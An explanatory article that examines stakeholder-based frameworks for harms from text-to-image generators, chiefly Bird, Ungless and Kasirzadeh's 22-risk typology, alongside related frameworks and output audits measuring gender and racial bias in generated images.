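# Harm stakeholder frameworks for text-to-image generation

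## What a text-to-image system is and who has a stake in it

A text-to-image system is software that produces a picture from a written request, or prompt. Someone types "a baker outside her shop in the rain" and gets a picture a few seconds later. The core of the system is a model, which is a very large mathematical function. A company or laboratory sets the function's numerical values, called weights, by fitting them to huge numbers of existing pictures and their captions. Most people use the model through a website or an app, with filters that block some requests and some results. "System" here means the model, the filters, and the website or app together.

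Text-to-image systems can hurt people who have never used one. An illustrator may find images in her style being sold very cheaply, and a schoolgirl may find her face on a nude body. Harm stakeholder frameworks sort such harms by who is involved. A stakeholder is any person, group or body that shapes a system or is affected by it. *Typology of Risks of Generative Text-to-Image Models* (Bird, Ungless and Kasirzadeh, 2023) provides the main framework for image generators. It reviews the research literature and matches 22 risks to six stakeholder groups.

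Bird and colleagues wrote about systems such as DALL-E 2 and Midjourney, and the field has changed since. OpenAI planned to retire DALL-E 2 and DALL-E 3 on 12 May 2026, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s new image model reasons before it draws*. The company's newest model dates from November, and OpenAI says in *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026) that its tools produce 4 billion images a week. Artificial Analysis' *Text to Image Leaderboard* ranks generators by people's votes between unlabelled pictures. Its newest entries date from September 2026, and OpenAI's previous models hold the top three places, followed by Grok Imagine Image 2.0 from SpaceXAI, Microsoft's MAI-Image-2.6, Google's Nano Banana 2 and Meta's Muse Image. Midjourney is still in business and announced its latest model in *Version 8.2*.

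DALL-E 2 ranks 163rd of 165 on the same leaderboard. It scores 542 and the leader scores 1,195. On the usual Elo scale, which is also used in chess, that gap means voters would prefer the newer model's picture about 98 times in 100. This matters when reading the research on harm because many of the studies that Bird and colleagues reviewed tested DALL-E 2 or early versions of Stable Diffusion, an openly released model that now ranks just as low.

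### One photograph, from the camera to the poster

Suppose a photographer in Porto takes a portrait of a baker in front of the baker's shop and posts it on her own website with the caption "Baker outside her shop, Porto". If the picture ends up in a training set, the photographer is a *data source*, someone who made an image used in training, and the baker is a *data subject*, someone who appears in one. They might never find out. Bird and colleagues point out that the usual ways of collecting data often give creators no chance to consent.

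Collection is mostly automatic. A program called a crawler goes from web page to web page and records each image with the words attached to it. LAION-5B, a public collection, holds more than five billion such pairs. Nobody can look through that many by hand, and Bird and colleagues note that private medical information has turned up in the collection. The caption is as important as the picture because it links the word "baker" to aprons, flour and shop fronts.

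Next a *developer*, whoever builds or trains the model, fits the weights to the pairs. Bird and colleagues describe several designs, of which diffusion had the best results when they wrote. The developer takes the portrait and mixes it with random noise, like the snow on an old television, in varying amounts. In symbols, the noisy picture at step t is

xₜ = √aₜ · x₀ + √(1 − aₜ) · ε

where x₀ is the original photograph, ε is the noise, and aₜ is a number that falls from nearly 1 (almost all photograph) to nearly 0 (almost all noise). The model receives the noisy picture, the step number and the caption, and has to predict the noise. The training procedure then adjusts the weights slightly so as to shrink the squared difference between the predicted noise and the real noise, and repeats this across the whole collection many times over. To make a new picture, the software runs the process the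 other way. It starts from pure noise and removes a little of the predicted noise at each step, with the user's prompt in the caption's place, until a picture is left that fits the words.

The baker's portrait usually leaves only a minute change to some of the finished model's weights. But Bird and colleagues cite studies in which Stable Diffusion and Google's Imagen produced near-identical copies of training images, so the model could in principle reproduce the portrait.

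The leading systems of 2026 may no longer use diffusion. A course guide from the University of Virginia lists one model, DeepSeek's Janus-Pro, that instead generates a picture piece by piece, much as a language model writes a sentence word by word. OpenAI declined to tell reporters which approach Images 2.0 uses, according to The Next Web. The difference matters little to the photographer and the baker, because both kinds of model need captioned pictures for training.

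A developer can filter at three points, by deleting images from the training set, refusing certain prompts, or checking the finished picture before anyone sees it. Some developers also attach metadata to the file that records its origin. The Next Web mentions both content filters and such metadata in its account of Images 2.0. Bird and colleagues cite work arguing that filtering can make a model's biases worse.

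The developer can then keep the model's weights private and sell access, or publish them so that anyone can download and run the model. The highest-ranked model with published weights on the leaderboard is Alibaba's Qwen-Image-2.1, in eighteenth place. Whoever offers or uses the model in a product or service is a *deployer*. OpenAI deploys its own models in ChatGPT, but the developer and deployer are often different. The Next Web's *OpenAI now supplies the image models inside Adobe’s creative studio* reports that Adobe has put one of OpenAI's image models into Firefly, its creative software. Firefly customers who use that model deal with Adobe, which did not train it.

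When a model's weights are published, people can fine-tune it, which means continuing its training on a small set of chosen pictures. Twenty portraits by the Porto photographer might be enough to reproduce her lighting and framing on demand. Bird and colleagues describe people retraining models on particular artists' work, and others doing so to get specific sexual content. A person who fine-tunes a model becomes a small-scale developer as well as a customer, and any filter built into the original company's service doesn't carry over to the fine-tuned model.

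A café owner in another city, the *user*, asks an app for "a friendly baker outside her shop" and prints the result on a poster. A passer-by who mistakes the woman on the poster for a real employee is an *affected party*, because the image influenced him even though he didn't ask for it. A local photographer who would otherwise have had the job is also an affected party. If the baker in Porto learns that her portrait was in the training set and complains to a data protection authority, the authority acts as a *regulator*, a public body that makes or enforces rules for these systems.

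The café owner may put the picture from her poster on her website with a caption, where a later crawler can collect it as training data. Bird and colleagues worry that stereotyped pictures could enter later training sets this way, including those for other technologies such as robots.

### One person in several roles

The same person can have more than one role. The café owner became a data source when a developer trained a model on the image of a baker she had generated. The photographer is a data source, but she is also a user if she makes backdrops with a generator, and an affected party if a magazine stops commissioning her because generated portraits are cheaper. If she had photographed herself, she would be the data subject too. Bird and colleagues list creative workers as both data sources and affected parties.

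Companies can also have more than one role, as OpenAI does when it both trains and sells its models. Users sometimes help improve a system as well as use it. When Midjourney announced its newest model, it thanked users for rating images and credited them with making the update possible. Those users influenced what the system produces for everyone else, though the announcement doesn't mention paying them.

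Because one person can hold several roles, adding up harms role by role can count the same person twice. A person's interests can also conflict across roles. Cheap generated backdrops help a photographer as a user but hurt her as a source, and sorting by role won't settle which matters more to her.

### Where the list of roles comes from

The current use of the word "stakeholder" comes largely from management theory. In *Strategic Management* (1984), R. Edward Freeman argued that managers should attend to every group that can affect a firm's pursuit of its aims or be affected by it, not only to shareholders. Because this definition includes both kinds of group, a list of stakeholders can contain a powerful developer and a powerless passer-by. Researchers in value sensitive design, an approach to building technology that Batya Friedman and others developed from the 1990s on, brought a similar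 idea to computing. They distinguish direct stakeholders, such as the café owner, who interact with a system, from indirect stakeholders, such as the passer-by, who don't interact with it but are affected by it.

Bird and colleagues started from a list in *What Do We Want From Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)?* (Langer, Oster and colleagues, 2021), which is about the narrower question of who needs explanations of what an AI system does, and why. Langer, Oster and colleagues took their definition of a stakeholder from a dictionary and their five classes from earlier work on explainability: users, developers, affected parties, deployers and regulators. Their typical user is a doctor, judge or loan officer who acts on a system's recommendation, and their typical affected party is the patient, defendant or applicant whom the recommendation concerns. Their deployer is the hospital manager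 who decides to introduce the system.

Langer and colleagues' list of stakeholder classes was made for explanations of decisions, so it fits image generation imperfectly. No one makes a decision about the passer-by who sees the poster, and the café owner wants a picture, not advice. More importantly, the list has no separate class for the people whose work or faces went into the training data. Langer and colleagues warned that their list might be incomplete because it rested on research mostly from computer science. They also said that one person can belong to several classes.

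Bird and colleagues filled the gap by keeping developers, users, regulators and affected parties and adding data sources and data subjects, for a total of six groups. The addition is probably their most useful contribution to the list, because without it the photographer and the baker would be grouped under "affected parties" with everyone who sees a generated image.

They did leave deployers out, and that omission looks costlier now than it did in 2023, when the firms they named mostly ran their own models. Adobe can decide which prompts Firefly accepts, who may open an account and what happens to a complaint. In a list without deployers those decisions fall either to OpenAI, which does not run Firefly, or to the customer, who has no say in them. (The law draws its lines elsewhere again. As Hummel, Stenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Bidirectional Relationship Between XAI and Regulation*,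 explain, the EU's AI Act defines a deployer as anyone using a system under their own authority outside purely personal activity, which would seem to take in the café owner.)

### Data subjects and people depicted

"Data subject" is an awkward term because data protection law already uses it for a person whose personal data someone else processes. *Bridging the Transparency Gap* (Gyevnar, Ferguson and Schafer, 2023) describes some of the rights these people have under the GDPR, the EU's data protection regulation, such as contesting a decision based solely on automated processing and obtaining meaningful information about the logic behind it. The legal term is in one way much wider than the one in Bird and colleagues' framework, because the café owner is a data subject in law as soon as the app stores her name and email address, though no picture of her was ever in a training set. It is also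 narrower in another way, because a baker seen from behind, whom nobody could identify, appears in a training image but probably has no claim under the regulation. From here on, "data subject" has only the framework's meaning, a person who appears in a training image.

A *person depicted* is an identifiable real person shown in a generated image. This person is often not the data subject. The baker's portrait may help train a model that never produces anyone resembling her, and a man with no pictures online can become a person depicted if a colleague uploads a snapshot of him and asks for a variation. Current systems offer this kind of upload as a feature, and OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026) advertises that the model has become better at preserving the subjects of reference photos.

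Bird and colleagues blur the distinction between people in the training images and people shown in the output. They define data subjects by their presence in the training images, but also list "subjects" as the people at risk from sexual images and from reproduction of a likeness, where the victim is whoever the picture shows. The two groups need different remedies. Deleting every photograph of the baker from the training set would not protect her if someone uploaded a snapshot of her. A filter on uploads might stop the snapshot, but it would not address the use of her photographs in training without her consent.

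### Representational and allocative harm

Researchers on bias in AI commonly distinguish two kinds of harm to groups. One is *representational harm*, which comes from how a group is shown, for example when it is stereotyped or left out. Bird and colleagues report a test of Stable Diffusion in which the images of software developers showed only men, although women also work in the profession. The harm comes from the view of the world that the images present together, even if no particular woman lost a job because of them.

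*Allocative harm* means withholding a resource or opportunity from a group. Suppose two people pay the same amount for an image service, but one writes her prompts in a dialect that was rare in the training captions. Her pictures miss what she asked for, so she gets less for her money. Bird and colleagues include dialect bias in their list for this reason, but they cite no study that measured or even predicted it.

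A harm of depiction can lead to a lost opportunity. If schools fill their careers leaflets with generated pictures of software developers who are all men, some girls may decide not to apply for the course. This effect would be much harder to demonstrate than the stereotype, because a researcher can count the men in a few hundred pictures in an afternoon but would have to follow the girls for years.

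The two terms do not cover every harm, and Bird and colleagues also use plainer labels such as financial loss, emotional harm and loss of privacy. The Porto photographer's missing commissions count as financial loss because she loses the work as an individual in a changing market, whatever group she belongs to.

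## Lists of harms drawn from the research literature

Bird and colleagues arrived at these labels, and the 22 risks they attached them to, by reading other people's papers. This is a quick way to survey a new field because it doesn't require running experiments or finding people who have been harmed, but it will probably miss harms that researchers have ignored.

They began with eight papers. Five were about bias in training data or generated pictures, two about deepfakes (convincing fake pictures or recordings, usually of real people), and one about diffusion models. They used these as seeds to search Semantic Scholar, an index of more than 200 million academic papers, and got over 300 results. They judged 43 of the results useful for studying text-to-image systems. They found another 40 papers by hand, most of them technical.

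Bird and colleagues started with three broad categories before reading the papers: discrimination and exclusion, harmful misuse, and misinformation and disinformation. They drew the individual risks from the papers, then looked for gaps by comparing their results with research on other technologies and by asking which stakeholders the papers had overlooked. Without this last step, the list might have left out the workers who look through disturbing pictures before a company releases a model.

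The choice of seed papers probably shaped the result. Discrimination and exclusion is the largest category, with nine rows, while copyright has only one, even though artists and picture agencies were already in court over it. A team that started from five papers by copyright lawyers might well have given separate rows to copying a picture, imitating a style and training without a licence. The total of 22 therefore depends partly on how finely the reviewers divided the harms. They combined religious bias and ageism in one row but gave lost work for creatives and job replacement separate rows, although the two overlap. They acknowledge that their three categories also overlap.

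### Who has a say

Before turning to the risks, Bird and colleagues discuss how much power each of the six stakeholder groups has, and they find that developers have the most. Few can afford the computing power and storage needed to train a leading model, so a small number of companies and well-funded universities do most of the training, largely in the Global North and China. Such a narrow group may not notice what its data leaves out. Bird and colleagues cite tests in which models produced images of Western weddings, meals and clothes, and depicted every "couple" and "family" as heterosexual.

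Data sources can do little before training, and afterwards their main option is to sue. Data subjects are in an even weaker position. Much of the public argument was about copyright, which in a portrait normally belongs to the photographer, so it doesn't help the person pictured. The hardest case Bird and colleagues describe is that of sex workers, who have no control over the use of their pictures in training sets and aren't paid for it. People who make fake pornography often put a celebrity's face on a sex worker's body. Bird and colleagues also found a website set up to host models trained on images of particular sex workers, celebrities and public figures.

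Stable Diffusion had ten million users a day in 2022. Users of text-to-image systems include designers, hobbyists, authoritarian governments and criminals. Some people can't use these systems because companies block their country or because the model handles their language badly.

Bird and colleagues worry most about affected people who have little power to contest a falsehood, and they count women, people of colour and LGBTQ+ people among them. They discuss regulators in less detail, listing European laws that might apply and asking how to adapt them, but they don't judge whether a regulator could make a large developer change its behaviour.

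Their table of risks includes very little of this discussion. It has no column for power, so a company with its own data centres and a woman whose face someone has copied each appear as one word in a cell.

### The 22 rows

Bird and colleagues call a risk "anticipated" if researchers have mainly predicted it and "observed" if someone has investigated it empirically. The table below is a condensed version of theirs.

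| Risk | Stakeholders named | Kind of harm | Evidence cited |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Discrimination and exclusion* | | | |
| Cultural and racial bias | Users, affected parties | Representational | Both |
| Gender and sexuality bias | Users, affected parties | Representational | Both |
| Class bias | Users, affected parties | Representational | Observed |
| Disability bias | Users, affected parties | Representational | Observed |
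| Lost work for creatives | Data sources, users | Financial | Both |
| Religious bias, ageism | Users, affected parties | Representational | None |
| Dialect bias | Users | Allocative, representational | None |
| Moderation before release | Developers, affected parties | Psychological | None |
| Job replacement | Affected parties, regulators | Financial, emotional | Both |
| *Harmful misuse* | | | |
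| Sexual images | Data subjects, users, affected parties | Representational, emotional, financial | Both |
| Sexualised images of children | Data subjects, users, affected parties, regulators | Emotional | Observed |
| Violent or taboo content | Developers, users, affected parties | Emotional, incitement | Anticipated |
| Privacy infringement | Data sources, data subjects, regulators | Privacy | Observed |
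| Copyright infringement | Data sources, users, regulators | Financial | Observed |
| Cybersecurity threats | Data sources, data subjects, regulators | Representational, security | None |
| *Misinformation and disinformation* | | | |
| Reproduction of a likeness | Data subjects, users, affected parties | Representational, emotional | Both |
| Misleading harmful content | Users, affected parties | Representational, emotional | Both |
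| Fraud and scams | Users, affected parties | Emotional, financial | Anticipated |
| Biased detection of fakes | Developers, data subjects, users, affected parties | Allocative | Observed |
| Polarisation | Users, affected parties | Representational, incitement | Both |
| Miscommunication | Developers, users, affected parties | Allocative, loss of trust | Anticipated |
| Social and political instability | Users, affected parties, regulators | Loss of trust, incitement | Both |

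Users appear in 18 of the 22 rows and affected parties in 17. Data subjects and regulators appear in six each, and data sources and developers in four each. It's odd that developers are tied for the fewest rows, since Bird and colleagues consider them the most powerful group.

Seven rows cite no observed evidence, and four of those cite no evidence of either kind. The other fifteen cite 18 works between them, and nine of them rely on one work each. The evidence for class bias and disability bias comes from a single test of image generators by Federico Bianchi and colleagues, whose paper was also one of the eight seed papers.

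In a few rows the evidence doesn't fit the risk well. Bird and colleagues cite a study by Juniper Lovato and colleagues of how well people spot deepfakes. It is a reasonable source for biased detection, but it is also their only observed evidence for polarisation and for political instability. Their only observed evidence for creatives losing work is a study by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues of what language models might do to the labour market. They count the same study as a prediction in the row on job replacement. Without these two studies, the number of rows with no observed evidence would rise from seven to ten.

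Calling a harm "observed" may also overstate the evidence. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues extracted copies of training images from diffusion models, which Bird and colleagues count as observed evidence of privacy infringement. The extraction shows that a model can leak a picture, but not that a leak has hurt anyone. The evidence on sexualised images of children comes closer to the harm itself. Robert Wolfe and colleagues found that a Stable Diffusion model returned sexualised images for more than 30% of prompts about girls as young as 12. For boys of any age, the rate was no higher than 11% in either model they tested.

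A harm with an empty cell beside it could still be common, because the empty cells reflect what Bird and colleagues decided to count as evidence. They cite nothing in the row on moderation before release, yet later in the paper they point to press reports of Kenyan workers screening material for OpenAI on very low pay. They did accept a trade-press report as observed evidence of illustrators losing work at Chinese games companies.

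### What it means to be named

Bird and colleagues present the six groups as those most likely to feel the impact of the risks. Their explanations of particular rows suggest that they applied this definition loosely, and that not every entry in the table names a victim.

Regulators are the clearest example of a group listed for its duties rather than for any harm it suffers. They appear in the copyright row because they will have to work out who owns what, and in the row on sexualised images of children because they must help to prevent such images. This confusion probably arose because the list of groups came from Langer and colleagues, who reviewed more than 100 publications to find out what people want from explanations of AI systems, and matched each want to the classes of stakeholder likely to have it. Regulators belonged in that list because they want accountability. Bird and colleagues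 kept the class when they changed the subject from wants to harms, although generated images seldom harm regulators.

Bird and colleagues also list developers as stakeholders under miscommunication, because better training data could reduce it, and under biased detection, because developers ought to make the images their models generate easier to detect.

"User" covers the widest range of people. In the fraud row, the user is presumably the swindler. In the dialect bias row, it's someone whose prompt the model handles badly, and in the copyright row it may be someone who copies an artist's picture without realising. So we can't tell from the figure of 18 rows out of 22 whether users are the most dangerous group or the one most at risk.

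The count of six for data subjects is also unclear because it includes rows, such as sexual images, where the victim is usually the person depicted.

Some obvious victims are missing from the table too. Under cybersecurity, Bird and colleagues describe criminals using generated images to make phishing emails more convincing. The people who open those emails would be affected parties, but that row lists only data sources, data subjects and regulators. The table also omits the deployer, who could close the criminals' accounts.

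Freeman defines a stakeholder as anyone who affects an enterprise or is affected by it, and most of the names in the single column fit that definition. The column is useful as a reminder of whom to think about, but using it to decide who should pay or who should act causes problems.

### One row taken apart

It helps to ask separately who causes a harm, who bears it and who can prevent it. For example, Bird and colleagues name data subjects, users and affected parties in their row on sexual images, but that row covers at least two different events. A man might upload a photograph of a colleague and ask for a nude version, or a woman might type a harmless prompt and get an explicit picture she didn't want.

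| | Nude picture of a colleague, made on purpose | Explicit picture from a harmless prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Who causes it | The user, and anyone who fine-tuned a model for the purpose | The developer, by training on explicit pictures |
| Who bears it | The person depicted, and any data subject whose body the picture reuses | The user, and affected parties who come across the picture later |
| Who can prevent it | The deployer, by checking uploads and closing accounts; the developer, before publishing any weights; websites that host fine-tuned models; regulators | The developer, by cleaning the training set; the deployer, by checking pictures before anyone sees them |

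The user causes the harm in one case and suffers it in the other. The person depicted now has a separate label, which the original row lacked. Developers, deployers and regulators, all absent from that row, hold most of the means of prevention. The remedies also differ. A warning before explicit pictures would help the woman with the harmless prompt but not the colleague.

The bottom row of this arrangement is only useful if it names a particular action, because almost anyone could have prevented almost any harm by acting early enough. For instance, a developer can withhold a model's weights but can't recall them once thousands of people have downloaded them. People will also disagree about causes. Some would put the developer in the top row of both columns, arguing that it built the tool and could guess what some customers would do with it.

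### Responsible and affected entities in speech generation

Researchers on synthetic speech have already distinguished some of these relations. In *Not My Voice!*, Hutiri, Papakyriakopoulos and Xiang (2024) worked mainly from 35 reported incidents between 2019 and 2023 involving speech generators, programs that produce a synthetic voice. They tried to sort the incidents using existing lists of harms, but the categories didn't fit together well, so they borrowed the idea of a "pathway to harm" from environmental risk assessment. A pathway connects a responsible entity, which causes a harm, with an affected entity, which suffers it.

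Hutiri and colleagues divide responsible entities into creators, who put resources into training a system, and deployers, who use an existing one with little further training. They use "deployer" more broadly than usual, to include an anonymous criminal with a voice-cloning app, whom Bird and colleagues would call a user. For both creators and deployers, Hutiri and colleagues ask whether harm was the aim or a side effect. They sort affected entities by how they are exposed to the system. A person can interact with a generator, suffer because of it without using it, belong to a group it excludes, or be its subject, as when it clones her voice.

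Swatting shows why it is useful to record each party's role in a harm as well as its name. An anonymous caller uses a synthetic voice to report a bomb or another emergency so that armed police storm an innocent person's home. The police are affected because they interact with the voice and believe it, and they also become responsible when they break down the door. The family inside never heard the voice but may be injured. A list of names alone would include "police" once, without showing whether they were affected, responsible or both.

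The cases of voice actors are similar to that of the Porto photographer. Companies built synthetic voices from the actors' recordings, in some cases under contracts signed in 2005 and 2016, long before the actors could have foreseen such a use. The actors lost income. Hutiri and colleagues class this as harm from creation with profit as the motive, so a company can be responsible for harm it did not intend.

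Hutiri and colleagues think their scheme would carry over to pictures. A victim of fake pornography would have her "face and body image taken", just as a voice actor has his voice taken, and historically false pictures would count as misrepresentation and erasure. They blame companies that sell voice cloning without adequate safeguards for making fraud easier, and their discussion suggests remedies such as tighter access to models and letting people opt out of training data. But the scheme itself doesn't cover prevention, so readers have to work out who could have stopped a given incident.

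Collections of incidents also miss some harms. Hutiri and colleagues found no incidents of exclusion from speech generators, though they expect such harms among people with speech impediments, for whom the systems may not work. A harm usually enters a database only if there is an event and somebody reports it. When a stereotype builds up over thousands of pictures, there is neither a single event nor a person to report it. By contrast, Bird and colleagues, who worked from papers, have six rows on bias. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025) later applied the separation of causes from victims to a much larger set of incidents.

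### Problems placed along a model's life

*Situating the social issues of image generation models* (Katirai, Garcia and colleagues, 2023) sorts the literature into seven clusters of issues: data, intellectual property, bias, privacy, and effects on the informational, cultural and natural environments. It then places each cluster along four phases of a model's life, which are collecting data, designing the model, deploying it and using the images it generates. The last phase leads back to the first when those images end up in new training sets.

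Grouping problems by when they arise reveals connections that a list of victims would not show. Katirai and colleagues give two examples. Artists on the website ArtStation wrote detailed descriptions of their pictures to make them accessible to people with disabilities. This gave developers a ready supply of captioned images, which led to an intellectual property dispute. In the second example, OpenAI's researchers removed sexual content from DALL-E 2's training data, which caused women to appear too rarely in pictures generated from neutral prompts.

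The natural environment is the only cluster that Katirai and colleagues trace to every phase. They report that training one early version of Stable Diffusion took 150,000 hours of processor time and emitted the equivalent of 11,250 kilograms of carbon dioxide. Bird and colleagues mention environmental damage but leave it out of their table for lack of space. They note that the damage may fall hardest on poor communities that rarely use the systems, which would make them an extreme case of affected parties.

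Katirai and colleagues end with a grid of clusters against phases, leaving the cells blank for anyone assessing a particular model to fill in. The grid would be a decent checklist, but it's a weaker guide to responsibility than the stakeholder table. A category like "informational environment" doesn't identify who is harmed, so someone filling in the grid would still have to ask whose trust or livelihood was at stake. Most of the clusters also appear in several phases, so the grid doesn't much narrow down where to look.

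Their review was also less systematic, because they searched by hand, followed references from one paper to the next and stopped when they felt that little new was turning up. That suits a field that changes every few months, but nobody else could repeat the search exactly. The two reviews aren't independent. Katirai and colleagues cite Bird and colleagues, and both reviews rely on the same tests of bias by Bianchi, Jaemin Cho and Eddie Ungless, each with colleagues. Their agreement that bias is a serious problem should therefore count for less than two separate findings.

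### What counting papers can tell us

A literature review is useful for showing what researchers have studied. It can establish that a kind of harm is possible, if someone has produced it in a test, and it can identify neglected groups, which helps researchers plan further studies. Bird and colleagues noticed, for example, that studies of racial bias mostly compared Black and white people or dark and light skin, and included little about indigenous communities.

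The table can't show how often a harm happens or how bad it is. It has three observed sources for copyright infringement and one for sexualised images of children, but these counts don't measure which harm is worse. The number of rows is no better as a measure, since a reviewer can always split or merge them.

Combining more reviews doesn't show why some risks are rarely mentioned. In *The AI Risk Repository*, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024) set out to combine all the existing lists of AI risks, and by 2026 they had extracted 1,725 risks from 74 documents. Only 7% of the lists included risks from interactions between AI systems. Such risks may be unlikely or new, or researchers may have been reading one another's lists.

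Slattery and colleagues also tried to record causes, marking whether a human or an AI system brings each risk about, whether on purpose, and whether before or after deployment. In about a fifth of the risks they coded, the cause was unclear or lay in the interaction between humans and AI. This suggests that Bird and colleagues couldn't simply have taken the cause of each harm from the papers they reviewed. The "human" category also doesn't separate developers from deployers or users, and none of the three markings records who is harmed.

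### What later researchers kept

Later researchers seem to have found the list of risks more useful than the stakeholder tags. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of the Columbia Convening, a meeting on openness and safety in AI, includes the typology in a table of risk frameworks. The entry mentions 22 types of risk but lists only the nine under discrimination and exclusion, omitting the tags and all the risks under misuse and disinformation. A reader who saw only this entry would think the typology was about bias and jobs. *Algorithmic Harms Associated with Generative Model-Augmented Recommendation Systems* (2026), published three years after the typology, calls it an "extensive survey".

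People who build safety tests have tended to sort pictures by content. *UniSAFE* (2026), a benchmark for models that handle both text and images, has categories for violent, sexual and disturbing pictures and another for forgery and manipulation. The forgery category draws on earlier research into the social risks of text-to-image models. Sorting by content is practical because a tester can check thousands of pictures for nudity without knowing anything about the people in them. But it doesn't separate a nude picture of somebody's colleague, who has been wronged, from an equally realistic one of an invented woman.

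## Tests for stereotypes and exclusion in generated images

Much of the observed evidence for bias in Bird and colleagues' table comes from *output audits*, in which researchers generate many images from fixed prompts and measure what they show, for example by counting the women in pictures of engineers. Anyone who can prompt a system can audit it this way, without finding a victim or getting access to the developer's files.

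### How an audit works

An auditor starts by writing prompts that leave out the attribute under test. "A photo of the face of an engineer" mentions neither sex nor race, so the system has to fill them in. The auditor then generates many images for each prompt, because the results vary at random and a single picture proves little. Next comes labelling, usually by software that sorts the faces into groups such as "man" and "woman". The people in the pictures don't exist, so a label can only record how a face would strike a viewer. Finally, the auditor compares the images with a reference:

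gap = p − r

Here p is a group's share of the images and r is its share in the reference. Because p comes from a sample, it has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n), where n is the number of images. Auditors usually report a margin of 1.96 standard errors on either side of p.

Suppose an auditor finds that 10 out of 100 generated pictures of engineers show women. The standard error is √(0.1 × 0.9/100) = 0.03, which gives a margin of about 6 percentage points. Women make up 16% of engineers in the United States, according to the labour statistics that Gupta and Brown (2026) used in *Newer Is Not Fairer*. The gap is −6 points, give or take 6, so the auditor can't be confident that the system shows too few women. If 1,000 images gave the same share, the margin would shrink to 2 points and the shortfall would be clear.

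The auditor could also have chosen a different reference. Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, studied an early Stable Diffusion model that showed women in 10% of its pictures of engineers. Women appeared in 25% of the training images whose captions mentioned an engineer, but in only 10% of those whose captions contained no gender word. The same 100 pictures can therefore get five verdicts:

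| Reference | Women in the reference | Gap | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| US labour statistics | 16% | −6 | Slightly too few women, perhaps by chance |
| Equal shares | 50% | −40 | Far too few women |
| All training images of engineers | 25% | −15 | The model exaggerates its data |
| Training images with no gender word in the caption | 10% | 0 | The model copies its data |
| The prompt, which asked only for an engineer | Any share | None | Every picture is correct |

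Choosing a reference means deciding whose interest counts. Labour statistics suit a user who wants a believable picture of the profession as it is. A girl deciding what to study may care more about equal shares, since pictures that accurately show 16% of engineers as women could still leave her thinking that engineering is for men. The training data matters most in an argument with the developer about where the fault lies. If the reference is the prompt itself, a user who typed only "engineer" got what she asked for in every picture, because she did not specify a gender.

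Researchers who compare images with labour statistics must also choose which figures to use. The US figures have no single category for "cleaner". Women make up about 29% of janitors and 89% of maids and housekeepers, and Gupta and Brown used a weighted average of 46%. The models they tested showed women in 8% to 20% of pictures of cleaners. The lowest result is 21 points below the figure for janitors and 81 points below the figure for maids and housekeepers.

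### The first audits

In *DALL-Eval*, Cho, Zala and Bansal (2022) compared the output of three systems with an even split between men and women. They prompted each system for "a person who works as" each of 83 professions, generated nine images per prompt, and used another AI model to classify each person as male or female. Their score is the average distance from an even split, which is 0 for perfect balance and 0.5 if all the images for each profession show the same sex. Stable Diffusion scored 0.36, which corresponds to a split of about 86 to 14, and minDALL-E scored 0.20. With only nine images per prompt, a system that produced men and women with equal probability would still score about 0.14, so minDALL-E's score is weaker evidence of bias than it appears.

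*Easily Accessible Text-to-Image Generation Amplifies Demographic Stereotypes at Large Scale* (Bianchi, Kalluri and colleagues, 2022) compared faces generated by Stable Diffusion with US labour statistics, using 100 faces for each of ten occupations. The study's software classed 99% of the software developers as white, although only 56% of American software developers identify as white. It classed every nurse, housekeeper and flight attendant as female. The software could choose only between white, Black and Asian, so the racial figures are rough.

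They found that most of the generated cooks looked non-white and most of the chefs looked white, although a larger share of American cooks than of chefs identify as white. Simply exaggerating the real figures would not have produced this pattern. Chefs earn nearly twice as much as cooks, and the model seems to have linked whiteness with prestige.

Bianchi and colleagues also looked for exclusion. When they asked Stable Diffusion for a front door without naming a place, 99% of the results most resembled the doors it produced for North America. Some failures went against the user's own words. Stable Diffusion mostly produced people with darker skin when asked for "a white poor person", and when asked for a disabled woman leading a meeting, DALL-E showed her listening to somebody else. These failures are hard to defend under any reference, but Bianchi and colleagues picked such examples because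 they were striking, so we can't infer from them how often the failures happen.

Luccioni, Akiki and colleagues were uneasy about labelling pictures by race and sex, and tried to avoid it in *Stable Bias* (2023). They generated 2,040 pictures from prompts that named 68 combinations of gender and ethnicity, and used software to group the pictures into 24 clusters by visual similarity. They then generated pictures of 146 professions with DALL-E 2 and two versions of Stable Diffusion, and checked which cluster each fell into. Of the profession pictures, 40% fell into a single cluster, made up largely of pictures from prompts about white men.

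The shortfall of women was largest in the middle fifth of the professions, where women hold 47% of American jobs. In these professions, 32% of the pictures from Stable Diffusion 1.4 fell into clusters associated with the word "woman", compared with 6% of those from DALL-E 2.

This is hard to reconcile with the results of Bianchi and colleagues, who got a range of skin tones and both masculine and feminine features when they asked DALL-E for occupations. In July 2022, OpenAI had announced a technique for making its images more diverse, but it didn't fully explain the technique. Luccioni and colleagues couldn't tell whether OpenAI was altering their prompts, or even whether they were reaching the same model from one day to the next. Outsiders who audit a closed system can't easily settle a disagreement like this.

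In a study of how AI models trained on images and text from the web sexualise women and girls, Wolfe, Yang and colleagues (2022) compared generated images of girls with those of boys. Their prompts gave only a sex and an age from 12 to 18. They generated 100 images for each prompt and ran a detector for sexual content on them. The detector flagged up to 73% of the images of girls from VQGAN-CLIP and up to 42% from Stable Diffusion. The rates for boys were far lower in both systems.

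For ethical reasons, Wolfe and colleagues looked only at pictures for age 18. One of them judged 75% of VQGAN-CLIP's pictures of women to be sexualised, and another judged 88% to be. The detector had flagged 47%, so it probably undercounts. Researchers at the University of Washington later found that Stable Diffusion also tended to sexualise women from certain countries, including Colombia, India and Egypt.

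### Do models exaggerate their training data?

When Bianchi and colleagues write that a model "amplifies" stereotypes, they mean that its pictures are more lopsided than the American workforce. Other researchers use the word for a comparison with the training data, and that is where Seshadri and colleagues raised an objection. A model learns by fitting its training images, so it's odd that it should exaggerate them. They generated 500 images for each combination of 62 occupations and four prompts, and measured amplification as

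A = |G − 50| − |T − 50|

where G is the percentage of women in the generated images and T is the percentage in the training images. For engineers this gives 40 − 25 = 15 points. The average over all occupations was 12.57 points.

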